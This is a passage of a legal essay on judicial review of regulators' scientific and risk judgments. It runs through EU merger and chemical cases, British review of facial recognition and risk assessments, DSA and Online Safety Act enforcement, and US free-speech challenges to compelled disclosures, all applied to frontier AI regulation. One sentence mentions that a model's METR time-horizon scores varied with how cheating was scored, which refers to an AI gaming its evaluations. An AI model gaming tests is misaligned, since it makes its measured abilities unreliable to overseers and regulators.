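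Courts can also apply the precautionary principle against a public body that allows a product. Leonelli's *Judicial Review of Compliance with the Precautionary Principle from Paraquat to Blaise* describes the principle as an inner limit on the EU institutions' broad discretion. In 2007, for example, the Court of First Instance annulled the Commission's approval of the weedkiller paraquat after a challenge by Sweden. The Commission had failed to deal with studies linking paraquat to Parkinson's disease, and a field study had found a worker's exposure above the acceptable level.

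### Predictions in *Tetra Laval*

Merger control also depends on predictions. In 2001 the Commission blocked a merger between Tetra Laval, which dominated the market for certain drinks cartons, and Sidel, which made machines for producing plastic bottles. The Commission predicted that by 2005 the merged company would have used its power over carton customers to make them buy Sidel's machines, for example through tied sales or loyalty rebates. The Court of First Instance found the evidence unconvincing and annulled the decision. The Commission appealed, arguing that the court had reviewed the decision too strictly.

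In *Commission of the European Communities v Tetra Laval BV* (2005), the European Court of Justice dismissed the Commission's appeal. It held that the Commission had some discretion in economic matters, but that judges still had to check whether its evidence was accurate, reliable and consistent, included everything needed to assess a complex situation, and could support the conclusion. The Court thought this review especially important for predictions in which chains of cause and effect were "dimly discernible, uncertain and difficult to establish".

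That description fits most threat scenarios for frontier models. Suppose the Commission restricted Astra because it concluded from the model's virology score that Astra could help a novice make a pathogen. A judge could easily check whether the score was 55.78%. To test its reliability, she might ask whether a second run gave a similar result. She would expect the Commission to have considered any laboratory test with real novices. She would also have to decide whether a score on written questions can support a conclusion about what a novice could do in a laboratory. That last question is about substance, but she could answer it without deciding how dangerous Astra is.

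The Court required the Commission to consider what might discourage the merged company from abusing its position, including the illegality of some of the conduct. But it did not require the Commission to estimate the chance of detection and the likely penalty in every country, which it considered too speculative. The Commission could therefore probably predict misuse of an AI model without calculating how many attackers the police would catch.

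Quack, Ehlermann and colleagues concluded in *Antitrust and Competition Law Update* that *Tetra Laval* would in practice leave the lower court with the final say in disputes over the Commission's use of evidence in merger cases, because the Court of Justice would generally not reopen them.

### The density of titanium dioxide

The titanium dioxide litigation tested how far judges may take this kind of review in a scientific dispute. Titanium dioxide is a white pigment used in paint, medicines and toys. In 2017 the European Chemicals Agency's risk assessment committee concluded that inhaling the powder might cause cancer. In 2019 the Commission classified certain fine powders as suspected carcinogens, and manufacturers and users sued.

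Much depended on the Heinrich study, an experiment that had found lung tumours. The companies argued that the dose had overloaded the lungs, so the tumours might be weak evidence about titanium dioxide itself. To check for overload, the committee had to calculate the particles' volume, which is their mass divided by their density. It used the standard density of individual particles, but very small particles tend to form clumps, which are less dense because they contain gaps. A committee that ignored clumping could therefore underestimate the volume and miss an overload. In a hypothetical example, 10 milligrams of powder fills 2.5 cubic millimetres at a density of 4 grams per cubic centimetre, but 5 cubic millimetres at a density of 2.

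In *CWS Powder Coatings GmbH* (2022), companies successfully challenged the EU's classification of certain powder forms of titanium dioxide as a suspected carcinogen by inhalation. The General Court of the European Union found that the European Chemicals Agency's Committee for Risk Assessment had made a manifest error in accepting the study behind the classification. It also held that the classification did not meet the legal requirement to concern an intrinsic property of the substance.

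Weimer and Morvillo's *Out of balance* argued that the General Court had overstepped the limits of its review, and saw the ruling as part of a wider problem in the case law since *Pfizer*. Advocate General Tamara Ćapeta, who advised the Court of Justice on the appeal, also thought the General Court had gone too far and recommended overturning the judgment. In a passage quoted by the law firm Bergeson & Campbell, she wrote that the General Court had annulled the decision "because it disagreed with how" the administration had assessed the relevant factors, not because the administration had left any out.

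The Court of Justice agreed with the criticism but not with her recommendation. According to *The Court of Justice upholds the annulment of the classification of titanium* (Court of Justice of the European Union, 2025), the General Court was not entitled to decide which density was appropriate, because that required a scientific assessment. The Court of Justice still upheld the annulment because the committee had "failed to take into account all the relevant factors" when it calculated the overload (quoted in Bergeson and Hutton, 2025, *European Court of Justice Upholds Decision Annulling Harmonized Classification and Labeling*).

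The General Court called its ruling a review for manifest error, but it made a scientific judgment of its own when it chose between densities. The Court of Justice kept to limited review by relying instead on the committee's failure to consider clumping. I think the distinction is less clear than the Court suggests, because judges must accept some science about how particles behave in a lung before they can call clumping a relevant factor. But the science of clumping was well established, and a careful layperson could understand why it mattered.

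METR's time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol, which were 11.3, 71 or 270 hours depending on how METR scored cheating, would raise a similar problem. If the Commission relied on the 11.3-hour figure, a court should not replace it with one of the others. But the court could annul the decision if the Commission had never considered that the result depended on the scoring.

### Relying on the company's own studies

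The Commission will usually have to rely heavily on the developer's tests. The Court of Justice considered a similar arrangement for pesticides in *Blaise* (2019), after activists in France damaged containers of weedkiller containing glyphosate. At their criminal trial, they argued that the EU's pesticide rules breached the precautionary principle, partly because the company that wants to sell a pesticide supplies the safety studies. The French court asked the Court of Justice whether the rules were valid.

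The Court upheld them. It accepted that the company must prove its product is safe, since otherwise the authorities would have to prove that it is dangerous. But the authorities must assess the company's studies independently and consider the most reliable and recent research from elsewhere. They must not automatically give the company's studies the greatest weight.

*Blaise* would help a developer answer the objection that the Commission should never rely on developers' own tests. It would also help anyone who could show that the Commission had accepted those tests and ignored an outside evaluation. However, the Court was reviewing detailed legislation that prescribes what pesticide companies must test and how their laboratories must work. AI developers choose many of their own tests, so the Commission has more reason to doubt the results.

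### A hypothetical fine under the AI Act

Suppose the Commission finds that a developer failed to use state-of-the-art tests and released a model with an unacceptable risk of cyberattacks. It fines the developer €200 million, two-thirds of the maximum for a company with a turnover of €10 billion. The developer sues in the General Court.

The EU courts have unlimited jurisdiction over the amount of the fine but not over the finding that the developer broke the law, which they can annul but not replace. The table shows how the judges would probably treat each part of the decision.

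| Part of the decision | What the court would do |
| --- | --- |
| What "state-of-the-art" means in the act | Decide for itself |
| Whether the developer ran a particular test before release | Decide for itself from the evidence |
| Whether the tests showed what the model could do | Check for manifest error and apply the *Tetra Laval* questions |
| How much cyber risk is acceptable | Mostly leave this to the Commission, but check its reasons and whether the developer had fair warning |
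| How large the fine should be | Re-decide it; cancel, reduce or increase it within the legal maximum |

If the judges upheld the finding about testing but annulled the one about cyber risk, they could reduce the fine to, say, €80 million without sending the case back. They could also raise it, so a company takes some risk by suing. In a 2007 case about a vitamin cartel, the Court of First Instance increased BASF's fine slightly, from €34.97 million to €35.024 million.

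Competition cases suggest that the review of the finding would be fairly demanding too. In *Chalkor* and *KME* (2011), the Court of Justice held that judges may not use the Commission's discretion to avoid an in-depth review of the law and the facts. In those cases the Commission also had to prove the infringement, and the company got the benefit of any doubt. The same rule would probably apply to large fines under the AI Act.

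The Commission may therefore find it easier to restrict a dangerous model than to fine its developer. A restriction is preventive, so the Commission could argue, as the Council did in *Pfizer*, that it need not wait for proof. But a fine punishes past conduct, and if the Commission had never said what level of risk was unacceptable, the developer could reasonably complain that it learned the standard only when it was fined.

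Unlimited jurisdiction would not cover an order to withdraw a model. A court could annul the order, but the Commission would then have to decide again. The order would stay in force during the case unless a judge suspended it. Pfizer and Alpharma, the maker of bacitracin zinc, both asked for a suspension in 1999, were refused, and waited until 2002 for judgment. The titanium dioxide case took more than five years. A frontier model would be obsolete by then, so the decision on suspension could matter more to its developer than the final judgment.

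### Who else could sue the Commission

The developer can challenge a decision addressed to it, normally within two months. Member states can sue without showing a personal interest, as Sweden did over paraquat. A government that thought the Commission had been too lenient with a developer would therefore be the most promising claimant on behalf of the public.

To challenge a decision addressed to someone else, a person or company usually has to show that it concerns them directly and individually. Under *Plaumann* (1963), a decision concerns someone individually only if it affects them because of qualities or circumstances that set them apart from everyone else. The treaties relax this rule for some general measures, but probably not for a decision about one developer. A competitor might qualify if it had taken part in the Commission's procedure and the decision seriously harmed its market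 position.

Someone who fears a catastrophe would almost certainly not qualify to sue. In *Carvalho* (2021), families from several countries and an association of young Sámi, an Indigenous people of northern Europe, challenged the EU's climate targets as too weak. They argued that climate change affected each of them differently, but the Court of Justice held that this was not enough to distinguish them from everyone else. Under this rule, the more people a danger threatens, the harder it is for any one of them to sue. That seems perverse for catastrophic risk, but the Court has repeatedly refused to change it.

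They could try to reach the Court of Justice through a national court, as happened in the microscope case and *Blaise*. A national judge cannot annul a Commission decision but can ask the Court of Justice whether it is valid. The judge can do this only in a real case in which the decision matters, such as a damages claim by someone a model has already harmed.

A claimant can also sue the Commission for failing to act. They must first call on it to act, and can sue if it has not stated its position within two months. A refusal generally counts as a position, so the claimant would have to challenge the refusal instead. Private claimants face much the same standing limits in both kinds of case.

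A lawsuit over a regulator's failure to act is much stronger when the law sets a deadline. The European Commission had to adopt criteria for identifying hormone-disrupting chemicals by December 2013, but it missed the date because it wanted to study the economic impact first. Sweden sued, and in 2015 the General Court ruled that the Commission had acted unlawfully. Under the AI Act, the Commission "may" evaluate or restrict a model but does not have to, so a court would probably not order it to investigate a particular model, even if many experts thought it should.

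### Irrationality and expert predictions in Britain

British judges would consider whether a regulator's decision was irrational. Under the traditional test, from *Wednesbury* (1947), a decision is irrational if it is so unreasonable that no reasonable authority could have made it. Judges now also look for serious flaws in the reasoning. In *Law Society v Lord Chancellor* (2018), the High Court overturned a cut in fees for criminal defence lawyers partly because the minister had relied on a statistical estimate with a basic methodological error. This kind of review is closer to that in *Tetra Laval* than the *Wednesbury* wording suggests.

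In *Mott v Environment Agency* (2016), the Court of Appeal held that judges should give a public body extra latitude when it makes scientific, technical and predictive assessments. Mr Mott fished for salmon in the Severn estuary and had caught about 600 a year. To protect salmon returning to the River Wye, the agency limited him to 30 fish in 2012 and even fewer in the next two years. It relied partly on modelling of where the fish in the estuary were heading. The High Court found the agency's conclusion irrational, but the Court of Appeal disagreed.

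Mott still won, because the Supreme Court ruled in 2018 that imposing the limits without compensation placed an excessive burden on him and breached his property rights. A developer that could not fault a regulator's science might try the same argument against an order to withdraw a model. Its case would probably be weaker than that of Mott, a fisherman who had lost almost his entire livelihood.

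The Supreme Court was much stricter about omissions in *Finch v Surrey County Council* (2024). The council had approved more oil wells at Horse Hill. The environmental assessment counted about 140,000 tonnes of greenhouse gases from the site itself but ignored the emissions from burning the oil, which would exceed ten million tonnes. Sarah Finch, a local campaigner, challenged the approval. Everyone agreed that the oil would eventually be burned. The Court held, by three votes to two, that these emissions were an effect of the project and that the approval was unlawful because the assessment had left them out.

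Lord Leggatt, who wrote the main judgment, treated this as a question of law, so the council could not rely on the latitude that *Mott* gives to expert predictions. He also accepted that the law regulated the process and not the outcome, so the council could have approved the same wells after a complete assessment. A year later, the US Supreme Court reached nearly the opposite result in *Seven County*. The American judges treated the oil drilling that the Utah railway would encourage as a separate project, whereas Leggatt stressed that the oil from the wells would inevitably be burned.

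*Finch* might not require a regulator to assess everything that users could do with a frontier model. Leggatt contrasted oil with steel, which manufacturers turn into so many products that nobody could usefully estimate the resulting emissions. A general-purpose model is more like steel in this respect. But if Parliament expressly required an assessment of misuse, a regulator would have to make a prediction even if misuse was hard to predict, and *Mott* suggests that a judge would be slow to call that prediction irrational.

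## Decisions on risk assessments that organisations write about themselves

A frontier AI developer assesses its own product and has an obvious interest in the answer, whereas a regulator assessing a pesticide or an oil well is judging somebody else's project. European and British law already puts police forces, employers, online platforms and many other organisations in the same position as the developer. Courts have ruled on a few of their assessments. Regulators have found fault with several more, but as of early December 2026 no court is known to have decided whether the regulators were right.

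### The facial recognition trial in South Wales

Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, an organisation must write a data-protection impact assessment before it handles personal data in a way likely to put people's rights at high risk. If the assessment shows a high risk that the organisation cannot reduce, the organisation must consult the data-protection regulator before it starts. The regulator has eight weeks to respond, or fourteen in complex cases, and can forbid the project. This comes close to a licensing system for the most intrusive projects, except that the organisation itself judges whether the remaining risk is high enough to need consultation. Police forces follow similar rules, set out for Britain in the Data Protection Act 2018.

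South Wales Police began a trial of live facial recognition in 2017. Cameras filmed passers-by, and software compared their faces with a watchlist of 400 to 800 people. Over about 50 deployments the police may have scanned 500,000 faces, nearly all belonging to people they had no interest in. Edward Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner, sued the police. He said the cameras had filmed him in a Cardiff shopping street and outside a defence exhibition.

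The police had written an impact assessment, which Bridges called inadequate. He lost at first in the lower court, which held that an assessment fails if its author started from a "demonstrably false" footing or did the work in a way that was "clearly lacking". According to *Key points from the Bridges facial recognition appeal*, on the legal blog Panopticon, the police's paperwork "just about passed muster".

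Bridges won in the Court of Appeal in *R (Bridges) v Chief Constable of South Wales Police* (2020). The judges rejected some criticisms of the assessment because the police had acknowledged in it that privacy rights were relevant and that the cameras would capture large numbers of people. But the police had also assumed that the trial respected those rights. The judges had already decided that it did not, because the rules left officers too free to choose whom to put on a watchlist and where to use the cameras. They therefore held that the police had not properly assessed the risks to people's rights or planned measures against them.

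The defect was therefore a mistaken legal premise, not a skipped step. The judges did not check whether the police had estimated any risk correctly. A developer could make the same kind of mistake by leaving a danger out of its assessment because it wrongly believed that the AI Act did not cover that danger.

The police also lost on a point that was more about evidence. British public authorities must have "due regard" to the need to eliminate discrimination, and Bridges argued that the police had never found out whether the software made more mistakes with women or ethnic minorities. An officer had reviewed 290 alerts and seen no bias, although 82% of the alerts for women were false, compared with 66% of those for men.

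The judges noted that the officer did not know who had passed the cameras without causing an alert, so nobody could compare the error rates for men and women. There were 124 false alerts for men and 84 for women. If the cameras had scanned 10,000 men and 10,000 women, the error rate would have been higher for men. If they had scanned 10,000 men and 2,000 women, it would have been 1.2% for men and 4.2% for women.

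The manufacturer would not disclose its training data, for commercial reasons. The Court of Appeal found this understandable but held that it did not excuse the police from checking for bias themselves or getting independent verification. Bridges didn't have to prove that the software was biased, and the judges declined to choose between his expert and the manufacturer's. The police failed on procedure because they had not made reasonable enquiries, though the judges had to read the statistics to see that. The equality duty binds public authorities, so it would not apply to OpenAI's own assessments. It could apply to a police force that used an OpenAI model and relied on the system card without checking anything.

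The court was more lenient about another document, the police's policy on handling sensitive data. The Information Commissioner, Britain's data-protection regulator, thought the policy contained enough information, "if barely so", and the judges left the police to improve it.

The judges declared that the police had broken the law but did not order them to stop. Bridges and the police agreed that a declaration was enough. South Wales Police and London's Metropolitan Police later had the National Physical Laboratory test their software, as the judges had wanted. In 2023, about six years after the police trial began, the laboratory reported that differences between demographic groups were not statistically significant at the recommended setting, but that the software produced more false matches for black people at lower settings.

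Later litigation has tested the rules on using live facial recognition more than the assessments of it. In *R (Thompson and Carlo) v Commissioner of Police of the Metropolis* (2026), two claimants argued in the High Court that the Metropolitan Police's revised policy still gave officers too much discretion over when, where and against whom to use the cameras. The judges rejected this argument, according to Local Government Lawyer's *High Court upholds Metropolitan Police live facial recognition policy*. Page (2026) points out in *The legality of police live facial recognition policy* that the challenge was framed narrowly and so left significant questions unanswered. Starkey (2026) reported in *High Court challenge to Met Police's controversial use of facial recognition* that an appeal was planned.

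### An employer's assessment of icy paths

The UK Supreme Court examined an employer's assessment more directly in *Kennedy v Cordia* (2016). A home carer in Glasgow had slipped on an icy path while visiting a client and injured her wrist. Her employer, Cordia, had assessed the risk of slipping in winter and told staff to wear suitable shoes. Health and safety regulations required a "suitable and sufficient" assessment. The court held that Cordia's fell short because the company had never considered giving its carers anti-slip shoe attachments, which were cheap and which other employers already used.

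The judges did not give Cordia any of the latitude that courts give a public body's scientific predictions under *Mott*. But the hazard was familiar and the missing precaution was easy to identify. A claimant against an AI developer would need an expert who could identify a safeguard of comparable value that the company had ignored. She would also need to prove negligence, because since 2013 a breach of most British health and safety regulations has not by itself entitled an injured person to damages.

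### The Digital Services Act and the Temu fine

The EU's Digital Services Act applies its strictest rules to online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Article 34 requires them to assess the systemic risks of their services "diligently", at least once a year and before launching any feature likely to have a critical impact on those risks. These risks include illegal content and harm to fundamental rights, elections, public health and children. The assessment must be specific to the service and consider each risk's severity and probability. It must also cover design features such as recommender systems, which choose what each user sees.

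Article 35 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires very large online platforms to take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against the risks they identify. They must also pay for an independent audit every year and publish their reports, with sensitive material removed. The European Commission supervises both these duties and those of frontier developers under the AI Act, so its decisions on platforms are probably the best guide to how it would read a developer's assessment.

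The duty to assess a feature before launch has led a company to withdraw one. In April 2024 TikTok introduced an app in France and Spain that rewarded users for tasks such as watching videos. The European Commission suspected that TikTok had not properly assessed the risk of addiction beforehand and threatened to suspend the rewards. TikTok withdrew them and in August made a binding commitment not to bring them back in the EU, without the Commission having to establish how addictive the app was.

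On 28 May 2026, the European Commission issued the first fine for an inadequate risk assessment, charging the online marketplace Temu €200 million. The Commission's *Commission fines Temu €200 million for breaching the Digital Services Act* (2026) lists three defects in Temu's 2024 assessment. Temu had relied on general information about online shopping instead of specific evidence about its own service. It had not properly assessed how its recommender systems and paid influencers could spread illegal products. It had seriously underestimated how often customers would encounter such products.

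To establish the true frequency, the Commission had an independent organisation buy products from Temu anonymously. A very high percentage of the chargers failed basic safety tests, and many baby toys contained excessive levels of chemicals or had parts that could suffocate a child. The Commission also used data from customs and product-safety authorities.

A judge could confirm that Temu relied on generic evidence by reading its assessment alongside Article 34. Temu's underestimate of the risk is a substantive error, and proving it took evidence from outside the company. Such evidence would be harder to get for catastrophic risks such as pandemics, which can't be measured by ordering a sample of products. The Commission could test a frontier model itself under the AI Act, but this would show what the model can do, not how often someone will misuse it.

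Temu called the fine disproportionate and said it was considering its options. It objected that the decision concerned its first assessment under the act and did not reflect later improvements, according to Cyprus Mail's *Temu reviews options after EU imposes €200m fine* (2026). The company had a little over two months to sue, and no appeal is publicly known. In an appeal, the General Court would have reviewed the Commission's technical findings for manifest error and used its unlimited jurisdiction over the fine. In November 2025 the same court dismissed Amazon's challenge to its designation as a very large platform. That ruling upheld applying these duties to a marketplace, but the court did not have to decide whether any assessment was good enough.

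The Commission also required Temu to repair its assessment. Officials said they expected a "state-of-the-art risk assessment" based on scientific evidence and effective checks (Cyprus Mail, *EU fines Temu €200 million over unsafe products*, 2026). The Commission accepted a plan on 26 October. Under the plan, Temu will use "reliable metrics" to check whether its measures work, and will examine how sellers manipulate its features to promote illegal goods (The Brussels Times, *EU forces Temu to act after €200m fine under European digital law*, 2026). Temu has four months to carry out the plan, and must also produce an interim assessment covering the six months to 30 November (EconoTimes, *EU Gives Temu Four Months to Carry Out Digital Services Act Plan*, 2026).

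On 17 November the Commission preliminarily found that Temu's safeguards were also inadequate, which would breach Article 35. Temu had identified toys, electronics and cosmetics as high-risk but did not prioritise them for physical checks, according to The Brussels Times' *Temu faces monumental fines as EU flags weak safeguards for unsafe products* (2026). Temu can still respond before the Commission decides. If the Commission confirms the breach, it could impose a further fine of up to 6% of Temu's annual worldwide turnover.

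Regulators have pursued other platforms as well as Temu. In June 2025 the Commission reached a preliminary finding that AliExpress, another marketplace, had failed to assess and mitigate the risk of illegal products. Jahangir (2026), in *EU Tests Limits of Platform ‘Risk Assessments’ with €200 Million Temu Fine*, notes that in proceedings against Meta and other large platforms, regulators have examined how the companies construct and justify their assessments, as well as the resulting harm.

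### British regulators on Snap, 4chan and a suicide forum

The British decision closest to frontier AI concerned My AI, a Snapchat chatbot that used OpenAI's technology. In October 2023 the Information Commissioner provisionally found that Snap had not adequately assessed the chatbot's privacy risks before releasing it to Snapchat users, many of them children. Snap rewrote its assessment, and in May 2024 the commissioner accepted the new version and closed the case without a penalty. Because the dispute ended there, no court considered either version.

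Britain's Online Safety Act 2023 uses the wording that decided *Kennedy*. A service on which users share content must carry out a "suitable and sufficient" assessment of the risk that they will encounter illegal material, and must assess any significant change to the service before making it. If children are likely to use the service, it must also assess the risks to them. The communications regulator, Ofcom, can impose fines of up to £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher.

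Ofcom's case against 4chan, an American message board, began with a request for its risk assessment. The company ignored the request and a question about its revenue, so Ofcom fined it £20,000 in October 2025. A daily penalty of £100 then accumulated to its maximum of £6,000. In March 2026 Ofcom fined 4chan another £50,000 for failing to assess the risk of illegal content, with a further £200 a day if it had not assessed that risk by 2 April. In the same decision, Ofcom also fined it £20,000 for failing to explain in its terms of service how it protected users.

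Ofcom also fined the provider of an online suicide forum £950,000 in 2026. Antoniou (2026) reports in *Ofcom escalates Online Safety Act enforcement* that the forum had been cited in connection with more than 130 deaths in the UK. The provider had no suitable risk assessment, but the single penalty also covered failures to remove illegal material and handle complaints, so the amount attributable to the missing assessment cannot be determined. Ofcom found that the provider itself had pinned or reposted some of the content. It gave the provider ten working days to take steps including completing an assessment, and began preparing a court application that could lead to the site being blocked in the UK.

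These cases are little guide to how Ofcom would treat a careful assessment that reached the wrong conclusion. A provider that ignores the duty altogether is easy to fault, and a fine may not worry it much if it has no staff or assets in Britain. Companies can appeal to the Upper Tribunal, a specialist court that applies the principles of judicial review rather than simply deciding the matter again.

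In August 2025, 4chan sued Ofcom in a US federal court in Washington to oppose the enforcement as a whole, according to Katten's *Lessons learnt from Ofcom's first enforcement of the Online Safety Act*. The suit does not depend on whether 4chan's risk assessment was suitable, but American judges have sometimes been receptive to arguments against risk-assessment duties, as in *NetChoice v. Bonta*, a free-speech challenge to a Californian law.

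### Critics and defenders of self-assessment

Scholars disagree about whether such assessments achieve much. In *Regulating the Risks of AI*, a 2023 law review article, Kaminski argues that laws built around risk generally assume a technology will go ahead and try to fix its problems. Such laws work best for harms that are easy to quantify, can present policy choices as technical ones, and may fail to compensate people who are hurt. The light-touch versions common in AI law lack the feedback that companies get from being sued, and attempts to add feedback give industry a chance to influence the rules.

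Andrew Selbst, another law professor, defended assessments more cautiously in *An Institutional View of Algorithmic Impact Assessments* (2021). He wrote that an assessment should make a company think about harm early enough to change a system's design, and should leave a record that lawmakers can learn from. Because only the company has the necessary knowledge, it will always have some discretion over what it writes, and its wish to avoid liability and make money will weaken that early thinking. But he thought the record could be useful even if companies complied only partly.

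The sociologist Lauren Edelman and her colleagues studied 1,024 American federal court opinions on employment discrimination from 1965 to 1999. They found that judges increasingly treated the existence of an employer's grievance procedure or anti-discrimination policy as evidence of fair treatment, without asking whether it worked. If judges treated safety frameworks the same way, a developer could gain legal protection from a framework that had no effect.

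The criticism that companies produce paperwork on their own terms fits Temu well, because much of its first assessment could have described any online shop. South Wales Police did little better on discrimination. They wrote one equality assessment in April 2017, saw no reason for concern and never produced a fuller one. The manufacturer made its statement about its training data only after Bridges sued. This is also evidence against the claim that assessments force organisations to think about risks early.

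However, enforcement cases are a biased sample, because they would not include a company that found a problem during its assessment and quietly fixed it. Snap's second attempt and TikTok's withdrawal of its rewards suggest that the duty can change what companies do, at least when a regulator is watching.

TikTok's withdrawal is also a counterexample to Kaminski's point that these laws assume a technology will go ahead, though the other cases mostly support her. Temu kept trading, and the police could continue using facial recognition once they had better rules. None of the €200 million went to people who had bought dangerous chargers. Her point about quantifiable harm is harder to judge from the Temu decision. The Commission's evidence was most concrete where it could test products in a laboratory, but it also faulted Temu for neglecting the influence of recommender systems, which is much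 harder to measure.

Selbst's claim about records has the strongest support. The Commission based its decision partly on Temu's own risk reports. In *Bridges*, the police wrote in their impact assessment that they had used the cameras at "all event types", from concerts to indoor arenas. The judges quoted this as a sign that the rules set no real limit on where officers could use the cameras.

Because candid records can end up as evidence, a company's lawyers may advise writing as little of substance as possible. But vague assessments are also risky under Article 34, since Temu was fined partly for relying on generic evidence.

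## Free-speech challenges to compulsory risk assessments in the United States

An American company facing a fine like Temu's could argue that the government had no right to make it write a risk assessment at all. The First Amendment to the US Constitution limits laws that force people or companies to speak, as well as laws that silence them.

If a state required every AI developer to publish an essay on whether advanced AI is likely to wipe out humanity, a developer that thought the idea absurd would still have to discuss it under its own name and on the state's terms. Few judges would see a threat to free speech if the state instead required the developer to report how many people use its chatbot. A risk assessment usually contains both kinds of statement, so the outcome of a challenge depends heavily on which test the judge applies.

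### Three levels of scrutiny

The most lenient test comes from *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985). An Ohio lawyer had advertised that clients who lost their cases would owe no legal fees, without mentioning that they might owe court costs. The Supreme Court held that Ohio could discipline him for the omission. Under *Zauderer*, a state may require a business to disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial" information about what it sells if the requirement is reasonably related to a legitimate aim, such as preventing deception, and not unduly burdensome.

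Other rules about commercial speech usually face intermediate scrutiny under *Central Hudson* (1980). The state must have a substantial interest, and the law must directly advance that interest without going further than necessary, though the state does not have to choose the least restrictive method.

Courts generally apply strict scrutiny to laws that compel noncommercial speech on a particular subject. The state must show that the law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, and it loses if a less restrictive alternative would work. Few laws survive this test, so much of the argument in these cases is about whether the speech is commercial. An advertisement clearly is, but judges disagree about how far the category extends beyond offers to buy and sell.

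Courts may not apply the lenient *Zauderer* test to a required warning if its scientific basis is disputed. California wanted sellers of glyphosate, the weedkiller in the EPA case, to warn customers about cancer because an international agency had classified it as probably carcinogenic. EPA and most other regulators disagreed. In *Nawg v. Rob Bonta* (2023), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, held that the warnings were too controversial for *Zauderer* and failed intermediate scrutiny. California had less burdensome ways to spread its message than making sellers deliver it. Judge Schroeder dissented and would at least have let the trial court consider a newer version of the warning. Experts disagree about catastrophic AI risk at least as much as they do about glyphosate.

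### Reports on children's safety and content moderation

*NetChoice v. Bonta* (2024) concerned data-protection impact assessments, the same kind of document that South Wales Police wrote about their cameras. A California law required online businesses to prepare one before launching a service that children were likely to use. The business had to consider, among other things, whether the design could expose children to harmful content, and to make a timed plan for reducing the risks before children used the service. The state's attorney general could demand the assessment but had to keep it confidential.

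NetChoice, a trade association for technology companies, argued that the law forced its members to give opinions about speech. California replied that the law regulated how companies handled data. The Ninth Circuit agreed with NetChoice, applied strict scrutiny and blocked the requirement. It held that the law made companies give opinions on what might harm children and act as censors for the state. The court said California could instead have encouraged companies to offer voluntary content filters, or educated parents and children about the risks.

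The judges also indicated that a duty to measure and report other kinds of risk might be acceptable. They objected to this duty because the risk was that children would see speech the state disliked. That passage is probably the most useful in the opinion for a state defending a law about biological weapons or cyberattacks.

Less than a month later, the court decided *X Corp. v. Bonta*. According to *California Social Media Platform Reporting Mandate Likely Violates the First Amendment*, a post about the ruling on the law blog The Volokh Conspiracy, California had required social media platforms to report how their terms of service defined and addressed hate speech, extremism, disinformation, harassment and foreign political interference. The platforms also had to provide statistics on the content they had flagged in those categories. The trial judge had applied *Zauderer* because the reports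 described what the companies already did.

The Ninth Circuit reversed that decision and applied strict scrutiny. It distinguished publishing existing terms of service from restating them under headings chosen by the state, because a company that says how it defines hate speech is taking a position on a contested political question. The requirement to report statistics also failed, since a platform had to accept the state's categories to compile them. A statistical disclosure requirement therefore does not automatically survive a First Amendment challenge if the state has chosen controversial categories. California settled in 2025 and agreed not to enforce these parts of the law.

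### *Chamber of Commerce v. Sanchez*

The ruling closest to frontier AI risk assessments concerns climate disclosure. In October 2023 California became the first state to require large companies to report both their greenhouse gas emissions and their climate-related financial risks. The emissions law, SB 253, covers companies with more than $1 billion in annual revenue. The risk law, SB 261, covers those with more than $500 million and requires a report every two years on these risks and what the company is doing about them. The Dispute Index's *California SB 253 and SB 261 climate disclosure ruling, Ninth Circuit* (2026) gives the court's estimates that SB 253 covers about 1,971 companies and SB 261 about 2,675.

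SB 253 divides a company's emissions into three "scopes". Scope 1 covers emissions from sources the company owns or controls, such as its boilers and vehicles. Scope 2 covers emissions from producing the electricity and heat it buys. Scope 3 covers all other emissions in its supply chain and among its customers, including those from the use of its products.

The US Chamber of Commerce and other business groups sued over California's climate disclosure laws in January 2024. The trial judge refused to block either law. Dechert's *Ninth Circuit Narrows California Climate Disclosure Requirements* (2026) explains that he treated the required reports as commercial speech because investors could use them. He applied *Zauderer* to the emissions data and intermediate scrutiny to the risk reports, which he recognised as subjective and predictive. On appeal, the Chamber's *Opening Brief* (2025) argued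 that the reports concerned no product or service on offer and that California had no record of actual deception to correct.

At the hearing in January 2026, the appeal judges questioned both sides about this difference. Mondaq's *What's Next For SB 253 And SB 261?* reports that they asked the Chamber how emissions reporting could be political if it only required companies to report data. They asked California how a narrative report could avoid being political when the law defined its contents so loosely. The state's lawyer answered that companies had to report what they were doing about climate change, not what they thought of climate policy. A company can disclose that a war threatens its supply chain without taking a position on the war.

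In a two-to-one decision on 9 November 2026, the Ninth Circuit let California require Scope 1 and 2 reports but held that the Scope 3 requirement and all of SB 261 were probably unconstitutional. Judge Jacqueline Nguyen wrote the opinion.

The majority treated Scope 1 and 2 reports as commercial speech because they contain facts about the company's own operations that matter to investors, lenders and insurers. The reports "function like product warnings in capital markets", according to a passage quoted in WilmerHale's *Ninth Circuit Allows SB 253 Scope 1 and 2 Reporting to Proceed* (2026). No company had to accept blame for its emissions or endorse California's policies. The majority concluded that the requirements probably passed intermediate scrutiny, so it did not need to decide whether *Zauderer* applied. It relied partly on studies in which compulsory reporting of this kind had reduced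 emissions by about 7% to 8%.

California also said it wanted to stop companies from misleading people about their environmental record. The court rejected this justification for lack of evidence. Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026) notes that the court record did not show companies routinely making misleading statements about climate change.

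The Scope 3 reporting requirement failed because it concerns what independent suppliers and customers do. The majority thought this too far removed from the company's own operations for the reporting to be commercial speech, so it applied strict scrutiny. Companies would have to rely on data from others or on industry averages, which might be inaccurate, and California had no evidence that Scope 3 reporting reduced emissions.

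SB 261 failed because it would require companies to predict future laws, lawsuits and damage to their reputations, and to judge how climate change should affect their business strategy. The majority called these "subjective ideological assessments", as quoted by WilmerHale. It also thought California had less restrictive options, such as encouraging voluntary reports or regulating emissions directly.

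The line between facts and judgements is less clear than the ruling suggests, since even the emissions figures that companies report are partly estimates. The majority's reasoning is most persuasive for the strategic parts of SB 261, which require a company to explain how it thinks a business should respond to climate policy. It is weaker for physical hazards, because a prediction that rising seas will flood a warehouse is hardly ideological, even if it turns out to be wrong.

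Judge Mark Bennett, who had also joined the *X Corp.* opinion, would have blocked both laws entirely. According to National Law Review, he reasoned that a company's emissions data do not become commercial speech just because investors might find them useful. His objection has merit, because investors might find almost anything about a company useful, including its managers' political views.

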